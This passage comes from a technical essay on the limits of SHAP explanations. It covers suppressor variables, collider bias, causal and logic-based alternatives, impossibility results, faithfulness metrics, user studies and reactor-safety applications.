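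The Pearson correlation between $x_2$ and the target is zero. So is its correlation with the prediction, because the prediction equals the target. The marginal SHAP values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, with mean absolute values of 1.17 and 0.80. When $y=1$ and $d=-1.5$, for example, $x_1$ is −0.5 and points to the wrong class. The SHAP values are then −0.5 for $x_1$ and +1.5 for $x_2$, and they accurately describe how the model reaches its prediction of 1.

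A suppressor can have the largest mean absolute SHAP value of any input. Suppose ten sensors record the signal plus the shared noise, each with a little noise of its own, and an eleventh records only the shared noise. The best linear model gives each of the ten a weight of about 0.1 and the eleventh a weight of about −1. The mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.12 for each of the ten and about 0.80 for the eleventh.

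In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel's correlation with the target is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight, partly because that channel varies less. SHAP values account for this difference in variation. For their settings, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 1.56 for the first channel and 0.62 for the second. SHAP is less misleading here than the raw weights, but it still gives substantial credit to a channel with no signal.

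### How much credit SHAP gives a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what a range of explanation methods do with a suppressor. In their data, the target is again −1 or 1, and the inputs are

$$x_1=y+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2,$$

where the noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normal with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear. With its weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are

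$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

For $c=0.8$ and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The classifier is right in 97% of cases, compared with 87% using $x_1$ alone and 50% using $x_2$ alone.

The weight $w_2$ removes exactly the part of $\eta_1$ that $x_2$ can predict. What remains is independent of $x_2$, so the model's output is too:

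$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=w_1\,c\,s_1s_2+w_2\,s_2^2=\alpha\,c\,s_1s_2-\alpha\,c\,s_1s_2=0.$$

Both versions of SHAP nevertheless give $x_2$ credit.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the target | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation with the model's output | 0.85 | 0 |
| Mean absolute marginal SHAP | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute conditional SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The marginal SHAP values are simply $0.70x_1$ and $-0.71x_2$, as for any linear model whose inputs average zero. The conditional value of $x_2$ is more complicated, but Wilming and colleagues' formula simplifies to

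$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,w_2\,\bigl(x_2-\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1]\bigr).$$

Conditional SHAP thus credits $x_2$ only for the part of its value that can't be predicted from $x_1$. Adding $x_2$ first contributes nothing, because the output is independent of it. The ½ comes from the order in which $x_2$ is added second.

When $x_1=0$ and $x_2=-1$, the first input lies halfway between the two classes, so it is uninformative by itself. The second is evidence that noise has pulled $x_1$ down, which makes the probability of $y=1$ about 99.9%. The output is 0.71. Marginal SHAP assigns all of it to $x_2$, and conditional SHAP assigns half to each input. It would be hard to explain this prediction without mentioning $x_2$.

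### Measures that give the suppressor zero

Wilming and colleagues found that several other measures do assign zero to $x_2$. One is the "pattern", the covariance between an input and the model's output, which Haufe and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the weights of linear models. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend it to neural networks. Another is the M-plot, which shows the average output among cases with a given value of the input. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of that average, so its square is the numerator of the first-order Sobol' index.

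These measures agree because each compares the output with one input at a time, and the output is independent of $x_2$. Because they consider inputs one at a time, they also miss inputs that matter only together, such as two random ±1 inputs whose product is the output.

The last measure on the list is a Shapley value based on $R^2$, and the result depends on how the analyst computes it. For standardised inputs, $R^2$ equals the sum of $w_jr_j$, where $w_j$ is an input's regression weight and $r_j$ is its correlation with the target. One version keeps the full model's weights and sets

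$$v(S)=\sum_{j\in S}w_j r_j .$$

This Shapley value is then $w_jr_j$ for every input. The suppressor $x_2$ receives zero only because the formula multiplies by the correlation $r_2$, which is zero.

The other version fits a new model for each subset of inputs, as Lipovetsky and Conklin originally intended, and gives $x_2$ a nonzero value. Wilming and colleagues' formula makes this value about −0.11, but it is negative because the formula fixes the length of the weight vector instead of fitting the weights by least squares. With ordinary regressions, $R^2$ is 0.56 for $x_1$ alone, 0 for $x_2$ alone and 0.78 for both. The Shapley values are then 0.67 for $x_1$ and 0.11 for $x_2$, the suppressor, whose value is positive because it improves the predictions.

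### The statistical association property

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They believe that people assume such an association when they see an explanation. For instance, if a method highlights a brain region in predicting a disease, people will usually take that region to be a correlate or even a cause of the disease.

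*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically dependent on the target. SHAP does not have it, as the suppressor example shows. Pearson correlation with the target does, apart from sampling error, because statistically independent variables have zero correlation.

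Wilming and colleagues tested methods against this requirement on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the two left-hand corners of the image and a distracting pattern in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained only the distraction. They trained linear classifiers and scored each method on how well it separated the pixels that carried the signal from the rest. The pattern method, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly when the signal was strong. Pearson correlation came next, and averaged SHAP values did only moderately well. Correlation scored lower because of the upper left corner, where the distraction increased the pixels' variance, which lowered their correlation with the class but not their covariance.

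The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class. This definition favors measures built on that association and largely determines the ranking. The experiment shows that SHAP detects association with the target poorly, but showing that SHAP should detect it would take a separate argument.

The property forbids crediting an unassociated feature but doesn't require crediting an associated one, so a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it. It is also too strict for the ±1 product, where it forbids crediting either input. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that classes can differ only in the dependencies between features, and they leave a suitable definition to future work.

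A weaker requirement avoids this difficulty. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* distinguishes unconditional association, where a feature is informative about the target by itself, from conditional association, where it is informative once certain other features are known. A suppressor and each input of the product have only conditional association. The guide proves that, if a model exactly predicts the average target given all the features, a non-zero conditional SAGE value implies an association given at least one set of other features. The same holds for conditional SHAP. For such a model, $v(S)$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]$, so a feature that adds no information about the target to any set $S$ never changes $v(S)$ and gets a value of zero.

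Marginal SHAP fails even this weaker test. The guide's example includes two inputs that are nearly identical and have no relation to the target, alone or in combination with other inputs. A fitted linear model with interactions and a test $R^2$ of 0.997 contained the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$. The two parts almost cancel in every real case, but marginal SHAP would credit each input separately. This credit results from an accident of the fit, unlike the credit given to a true suppressor, which improves the predictions.

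### Breakfast and diabetes

Suppressor effects can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who ate breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate content of the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so the correlation between $C$ and $Y$ is zero.

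Martin and Haufe use the best possible prediction of the target, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]$, in place of a trained model's output. If a network has learned the correct probabilities, its conditional SHAP values equal the resulting Shapley values. A patient with a glucose reading of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 100 has the following probabilities of diabetes.

| What is known | Probability of diabetes |
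|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Carbohydrate intake | 0.15 |
| Glucose | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.02 |

The Shapley value of carbohydrate intake is

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(0.15-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.02-0.61)\approx-0.30,$$

and that of glucose is about 0.17. Across patients, high carbohydrate intake has negative values and low intake has positive ones, so a beeswarm plot seems to show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Marginal SHAP has the same problem, because the predicted probability falls when $C$ rises and $G$ stays fixed.

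This happens because of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes. Here it is glucose, which both breakfast and diabetes raise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the population, but they become associated among patients with the same glucose reading. If a large breakfast accounts for a high reading, there is less reason to suspect diabetes.

The value −0.30 correctly describes this patient's prediction. A doctor who sees a reading of 140 should worry less after learning about the breakfast. But it is a mistake to treat the value as a fact about carbohydrates and diabetes, and the plot contains no warning against this.

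The problem also affects relevant inputs. In Martin and Haufe's second simulation, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the probability of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. Two blood sugar measurements depend on both BMI and diabetes. The Shapley values for BMI are nevertheless mostly negative at high BMI, because a heavy patient's blood sugar is high partly for reasons other than diabetes. The correlation between BMI and diabetes is positive, which matches the direction of the simulated effect.

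### Setting the other features instead of observing them

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the feature under study differently from the other features in the coalition. The analyst observes the feature but sets the others by intervention:

$$\phi^{cc}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i,do(X_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S)]\Bigr).$$

They call these values cc-Shapley, for "causal context". If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose at 140 by infusion, the reading would contain no information about breakfast or diabetes. Knowing the breakfast would then not change the probability of diabetes, so carbohydrate intake gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. Glucose keeps its value of 0.17 because setting the breakfast is equivalent to observing it, since nothing else in the example influences it.

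An intervention cuts the links from a variable's causes to the variable, so it can block a route between two other variables but cannot open one. So if the causal diagram contains no open route between a feature and the target, every term in the sum is zero. Martin and Haufe conclude that cc-Shapley has the statistical association property as long as no causal effects cancel each other exactly. The method still credits both inputs of the ±1 product if they cause the target.

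Unlike SHAP values, cc-Shapley values do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient above, they sum to 0.17, although the predicted probability is 0.13 below the average. A cc-Shapley value therefore describes a feature's relation to the target in a causal setting rather than the feature's share of the prediction.

Do-Shapley, another causal version of the Shapley value, also intervenes on the feature under study. Neither this breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes, so both get zero. This satisfies the association property but hides the usefulness of the glucose test. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues explain the model's output, which both inputs do cause, and again make carbohydrates look protective. Asymmetric Shapley values, adapted to explain the target, give carbohydrates zero and glucose −0.13, which keeps the total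 correct. Martin and Haufe object that these values treat intermediate steps inconsistently, because $X$ gets credit if it affects $Y$ through a third variable but none if $Y$ affects $X$ through one.

To compute cc-Shapley values, the analyst needs a diagram of which variables cause which, including the target, and has to assume that no important common cause is missing from it. A program can then estimate each relation by regressing a variable on its direct causes, simulate the interventions, and train two models for every feature and every set of other features. This training limits the method to a small number of features. The diagram generally has to come from experts, but in special cases it can be learned from data. In a test on 3,000 random linear systems with nine variables each, Martin and Haufe recovered the diagrams with an algorithm that relies on the noise not being normally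 distributed, and the interventions removed the collider bias. The method does not apply directly to image classifiers, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next.

Ordinary Shapley values gave one protein a mixed or negative relation to the target protein in a test that used real measurements of eight proteins and a diagram from earlier research. The cc-Shapley values kept the slightly positive relation that the protein shows by itself. This is modest support, because the true importance of the proteins is unknown and the analysis assumes the diagram is correct.

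### The auditor's question and the scientist's question

The strongest argument against requiring important features to be associated with the target is that SHAP explains the model, and the model uses the suppressor. In the two-input classifier, replacing $x_2$ with its average lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%. An engineer who switched off the sensor for $x_2$ because it has no correlation with the target would make the system less accurate. Wilming and colleagues concede in their benchmark paper that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful, for example in debugging.

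*Explainable AI needs formalization* questions whether "use" is the right word. The best model's output is independent of the suppressor $x_2$, so one could equally say that the model makes itself insensitive to it. Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to different ways of changing $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. When $x_2$ varies as it does in the data, $x_1$ varies with it and the output shows no trend.

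An auditor may need to know about both. Suppose a hiring model predicts job performance from a test score and an applicant's group, coded as −1 or 1. Performance depends only on ability, which is standard normal in both groups, but the test is biased, so that

$$\text{score}=\text{ability}+0.5\times\text{group}.$$

The best model subtracts $0.5\times\text{group}$ from the score. Marginal SHAP gives the group entry a value of −0.5 or 0.5 for every applicant, which correctly shows that the model treats applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. The correlation between group and prediction is zero, which correctly shows that neither group gets higher predictions on average. If the auditor saw only the SHAP values and had the group entry removed, the model would have to rely on the biased score, and the correlation between group and prediction would rise from 0 to 0.45.

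A scientist usually wants to know which features are related to the target. In the neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know which brain regions carry a function before cutting, with the designer of a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through brain signals. The designer needs accurate predictions and should keep the heartbeat sensor, but a map that highlights it would badly mislead the surgeon. For the surgeon's question, correlation with the target, or a measure that also detects curved relationships, is a better starting point than SHAP. An association still doesn't identify a cause, since a feature and the target can be associated only because both depend on something else.

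Wilming and colleagues suggest using the two measures together by keeping only the features that are associated with the target and also influence the model. This removes suppressors and inputs the model ignores, but also features that matter only in combination with others.

A feature with a large mean absolute SHAP value and no correlation with the prediction may be a suppressor. To check, an analyst can plot the feature's marginal SHAP values and the model's predictions separately against the feature's value. If the inputs are independent, the best-fit lines in the two plots have the same slope. For the suppressor in the two-input classifier, the SHAP values fall by 0.71 per unit of $x_2$ while the predictions stay level. This difference in slope shows that $x_2$ is correlated with another input the model uses. $x_2$ is a suppressor if, in addition, it has no association with the target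 by itself and retraining the network without it lowers accuracy on new cases.

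## What a zero or a large SHAP value shows

An input with a SHAP value of zero can still affect the prediction, and changing an input with a large value may not change the output much, although people often read SHAP values as the effect of changing an input. In a linear model with independent inputs, for example, an input at its average gets a value of zero, however large its weight. Interactions can make the gap between a SHAP value and the effect of a change much wider, even without suppressors or sampling error.

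### Two inputs and four outputs

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) constructs a family of models small enough to check by hand. One of them has two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and returns these outputs.

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

At the point $(1,1)$, the output is 1. Switching $x_1$ to 0 changes the output to 0. Switching $x_2$ to 0 has no effect, because the output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$.

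The average of the four outputs is 1.5. Knowing only that $x_1=1$ gives an expected output of 1, and knowing only that $x_2=1$ gives 0.5. The SHAP values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5.$$

The SHAP value is zero for $x_1$, which can change this prediction on its own, and −0.5 for $x_2$, which can't. The calculation is correct. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, so the values add up to −0.5. Learning that $x_2=1$ lowers the expected output mainly because it rules out the output of 4. That output occurs at $(0,0)$, which can't be reached from $(1,1)$ by changing only one input. Learning the value of $x_1$ lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value averages to zero.

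The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. If the outputs in the top row are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, the SHAP values at $(1,1)$ are 0 and $\alpha$.

Over the whole dataset, mean absolute SHAP is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and the Pearson correlations with the output are −0.33 and −0.67. Both measures rank $x_2$ first, which is reasonable because switching $x_2$ changes the output by 4 whenever $x_1=0$. SHAP is harder to defend when its value at one point is used to predict the effect of switching an input at that point.

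### Relevance as a guarantee

The example comes from a series of papers by Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others, who judge SHAP by a logical standard. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) start from sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an "abductive explanation" if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

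In the example above, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Marques-Silva and Huang use a decision tree with four binary features that outputs 0 when all four are 0. Fixing the second, third and fourth features at 0 guarantees that output, and no other minimal set does, so the first feature is irrelevant.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero value, rank it above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

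Lookup tables may seem too artificial to matter for neural networks, so the later papers include continuous models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe one whose inputs are uniform between 0 and 2. With its free parameter set to 1/4, the model simplifies to

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1 & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ 2x_1-1 & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ x_1+7(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\ge 1\\ x_1+(x_1-1)(2-x_2) & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

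The four pieces meet without jumps. When $x_1=1$, the output is 1 for every value of $x_2$, yet the SHAP values at $(1,1)$ are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. The 2024 paper shows that such examples also exist among functions with any chosen number of derivatives. A large enough network can closely approximate any of these functions, so smoothness does not rule out misleading SHAP values.

The proposed remedy keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function. A coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For real-valued outputs, the analyst first chooses how small a change counts as no change. In the two-input table, the new value function gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The program nuSHAP estimates the scores by sampling feature orderings. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of recorded inputs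 and outputs, because a full check would take too long.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP, measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data and 0.00 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. One would expect low overlap between two scores with different definitions, and it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

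The new scores also lose information that SHAP provides. In the four-input model $f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4$ at $(1,2,2,1)$, freeing any one input allows the output to change, so all four must be fixed to guarantee the prediction. Each input therefore scores 1/4, whereas the SHAP values are 1, 3, 1 and 1. A guarantee over all possible inputs also doesn't depend on how probable they are, so an input that can change the output in one combination in a million is as relevant as one that can change it in half of them.

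### A different question

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures something other than relevance. Kumar and colleagues, who are critics of SHAP themselves, observe that SHAP values can answer the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" In the two-input table, this means explaining why the output is 1 and not 1.5. A good part of the explanation is that $x_2=1$ rules out the output of 4, even though $x_2$ is irrelevant to the guarantee. Létoffé and colleagues call any score that doesn't match relevance "misleading", so their proofs show that SHAP scores and relevance differ, but not that everyone needs to measure relevance.

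The reply successfully defends the formula, but it means that a zero can no longer be interpreted in the usual way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that eligibility criteria had "no effect" on patients' survival. The two-input table shows that this inference is invalid. An analyst who wants to drop a criterion has to test what happens without it.

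The average can also be an odd standard of comparison. Kumar and colleagues point out that sometimes no possible input produces it, so nobody who understood the situation would have expected that output. The two-input model, for instance, never returns its average of 1.5.

### Large values without a direction

An input can have a large positive SHAP value even when raising it would lower the output. One of Kumar and colleagues' examples has a single standard normal input $x$ and the output $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, which averages 0. Someone with $x=1$ scores 2, so the input has a SHAP value of 2. This is already the highest possible score, and raising $x$ to 2 would halve it, even though the positive SHAP value and the above-average input could be read as reasons to raise $x$ further.

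The size of a SHAP value also doesn't reliably indicate sensitivity when a model multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies $d$ independent inputs that each average zero, every input has a SHAP value of $f(x)/d$. At the point $(10,\,1,\,0.1)$, the product is 1 and each input gets 1/3. Yet adding 0.1 to the third input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 1%.

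Under the conditional rule, a value can depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst lists. Suppose the model is the product of two such inputs, $A$ and $B$, so that each gets half of the prediction. If the data also include $C$, an exact copy of $B$, then $A$ gets two-thirds, because $B$ or $C$ comes before it in two-thirds of the orders. $B$ and $C$ get one-sixth each. The model behaves the same on the data, but the credit for the information in $B$ has fallen from a half to a third. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one model could therefore disagree if only one listed both a sensitive feature and its duplicate.

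### When attribution is no better than guessing

These examples do not show whether such failures are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a flexible class of models, the analyst has no general way to rule them out. The proof relies on the fact that a SHAP value depends on the model's behaviour over all the background data, while the effect of a small change depends only on its behaviour near the case being explained.

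Four models illustrate the idea. Each has one input, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and the case is $x=0$. The function $h(x)=\max(0,\,|x|-0.5)$ is zero near the case, rises towards both ends of the range, and has an average of 1/8.

| Model | Behaviour near $x=0$ | SHAP value at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Rises | 0 |
| $-x$ | Falls | 0 |
| $x-8h(x)$ | Rises | 1 |
| $-x-8h(x)$ | Falls | 1 |

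A network with four hidden units can compute any of these functions. A SHAP value of 0 or 1 alone doesn't show whether the model's output rises or falls.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. It must be complete, which is another name for local accuracy, and linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP has both, and so does integrated gradients, which works like expected gradients but usually with a single fixed baseline. There are also two conditions on the setting:

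- The feature can vary on both sides of the case, and some background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Networks of reasonable size that replace negative sums with zero meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Under these conditions, for any model behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model has both. If an analyst uses the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, the detection rate that the test can guarantee across all the models is never higher than its worst false-alarm rate, so the test can't guarantee better results than a coin toss.

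Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three tasks. The first is testing whether the output responds to small changes in a feature. The second is recourse, telling a person whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The third is detecting a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis. The derivative succeeds at the first task when the changes are small enough, but SHAP is not guaranteed to.

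To test whether SHAP works better on trained networks than in the worst case over all models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether SHAP values predicted the result. For both recourse and spurious features, SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Derivatives and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

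The recourse experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because it used only one way of reading SHAP values, while the theorem covers every way. In the experiment, a higher SHAP value counted as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That test would fail for many linear models, because the SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is positive when both are negative. Dividing the SHAP value by that distance still recovers the weight exactly.

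### What direct queries settle

Anyone who can compute SHAP values can also run the model, and a few runs can answer many questions about how changing an input affects the output. In the two-input table, two extra queries show that switching $x_1$ changes the output at $(1,1)$ but switching $x_2$ does not. To assess recourse, the analyst can raise and lower the feature and compare the outputs.

Testing a continuous feature with a finite number of queries requires an assumption about how fast the output can change, because a narrow spike could lie between any two queries. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does. Then five queries, spaced 0.01 apart, are enough to test whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in that range, the nearest query is at most 0.005 away and must show a change of at least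 0.005.

The number of random queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of sensitive models without false alarms. This takes about two seconds at 10,000 queries per second.

Switching one feature at a time can also mislead. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example, switching either input alone leaves the output unchanged, even though the output depends on both. SHAP accounts for combinations of features, so it can suggest which joint changes are worth testing. Changing one entry in a direct query may also produce an input that could never occur, a limit shared with marginal SHAP.

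### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Researchers often try to decide which explanation is best by scoring each one's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight such scores and proves that three of them can reverse each other's rankings.

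The proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20 when all of them are present. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation's numbers predict the drop in score when one feature is removed. Sufficiency measures whether the top features alone keep the score high, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing them lowers it. Three explanations of the same prediction give these results.

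| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only those two (higher is better) | Score without those two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

A different method does best on each criterion, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is not measurement error. A list of attributions can be read as a forecast of what happens when one feature changes, or as a list of features that suffice for the result, and each criterion tests a different reading. The same point supports the reply to the relevance critique, because readers may or may not also take an explanation as a guarantee.

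One of their results connects a correlation-based score to Shapley values. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest baseline Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show that the same choice maximises

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\!\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right).$$

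Here $s$ is the model's score for default risk, $N$ is the set of $k$ reasons in the notice, and $D$ is a random group of factors, drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights. The input $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with the factors in $D$ replaced by those of an approved reference applicant. The correlation is high if the risk score falls most when the replaced group contains many of the stated reasons. Ranking notices of equal length by this correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the average baseline Shapley value of their stated reasons.

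This Pearson correlation compares replacements within one application, so it is not the correlation between an input and the output across a dataset. The equivalence also makes the score useless as independent evidence for baseline Shapley values, because the reasons with the largest values always score highest, whatever the model does.

The features with the largest Shapley values may not be the right reasons to give. In an example from the same paper, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. A record of late payments adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The baseline Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 respectively, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed entries.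 If the credit-use entry were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

### Decisions with and without explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested how Shapley values affect people's decisions. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets. Each case came with either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The display was otherwise the same. The models were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, so the results may not carry over to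 neural networks.

No version of SHAP reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. With marginal SHAP, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those without an explanation, with a standard error of 0.14. This result is compatible with no effect or moderate harm.

Confidence rose more clearly. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional SHAP and 1.49 times as high with a baseline of average values. The ratio for marginal SHAP was 1.11, which was within the range of chance, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong for that method. They also see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants.

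Explanations that scored better on the usual benchmarks, which test the effect of removing or restoring features, were not clearer to the analysts and did not make them more confident. Analysts were less confident with explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, although designers often assume these are easier to understand.

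## Studies that apply SHAP and correlation to the same problem

Engineers often use SHAP to find which inputs most affect the output of a slow simulation, and many cite the limits of correlation as their reason. In *Applying Shapley Effect for Sensitivity Analysis During Reactor Transient*, Foad, Elzohery and colleagues (2026) studied a standard test problem in which a nuclear reactor's power changes over time. The inputs are cross sections, which measure how likely neutrons are to react with the material in the core, and the output is the core's power. They trained a deep neural network to imitate the simulation and used the network to compute Shapley effects.

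They describe Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation as "typically limited to linear relationships and independent input parameters". The first limit applies only to Pearson correlation. Kendall correlation is the number of pairs of cases in which the input and the output have the same order, minus the number in which they have opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Like Spearman correlation, it requires only a monotone relation. If the power always rises with a certain cross section, both will detect this however steep the rise is.

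Dependence between inputs is a better reason to avoid correlation. All three coefficients can be computed for dependent inputs, but an input may then be correlated with the power only because it is correlated with another input. Foad and colleagues also warn that Sobol' indices can be negative when inputs are dependent. A first-order index is a ratio of variances, so only estimation error can make it negative. A second-order index can be negative even without estimation error, because it subtracts both first-order indices from the share of variance that two inputs explain together. For the model $f(x)=x_1$ and an unused input $x_2$ that has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, the second-order index is $1-1-0.64=-0.64$. Shapley effects are never negative, but they still assign the unused input a positive share of the variance.

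### A hundred runs for 49 inputs

Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Study of XAI Application to Severe Accident Uncertainty Analysis*, examined a simulated accident in which a reactor's cooling pipe breaks and the emergency cooling does not start. They wanted to know which of 49 uncertain inputs determine when the reactor vessel fails. In 100 runs, the failure time ranged from 3.7 to 9.7 hours.

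Safety analysts often choose about 100 runs because of Wilks' formula, which gives the number of runs needed to bound the output. For example, 59 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of outcomes, because $1-0.95^{59}\approx0.95$. The formula doesn't account for the number of inputs, so it doesn't guarantee enough runs to rank them.

Joo and colleagues argue that correlation can be unstable with so few runs, and a rough calculation supports this. With 100 runs, the correlation between the output and an irrelevant input has a standard error of about 0.1, so if all 49 inputs were irrelevant, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.25. Partial rank correlation is noisier, with a standard error of about 0.14, because it also adjusts for the 48 other inputs.

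The study then used SHAP, with XGBoost instead of a neural network as the surrogate. Adding 200 artificial runs to the training data, each a weighted average of the inputs and outputs of real runs, made the surrogate less accurate. Its mean absolute error on test data rose from 325 to 425 seconds, and its mean percentage error from 2.1% to 2.8%.

Averaging old runs cannot make up for a shortage of data, because it adds no information about the simulation and assumes that the output is linear between runs. Suppose the output is $x^2$, and two real runs at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ both return 1. Their average is an artificial run at $x=0$ with an output of 1, but the correct output is 0. The artificial runs flatten the curves that SHAP is supposed to reveal. Joo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to this kind of nonlinearity, but their results don't support their claim that the framework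 is a practical solution to the shortage of runs.

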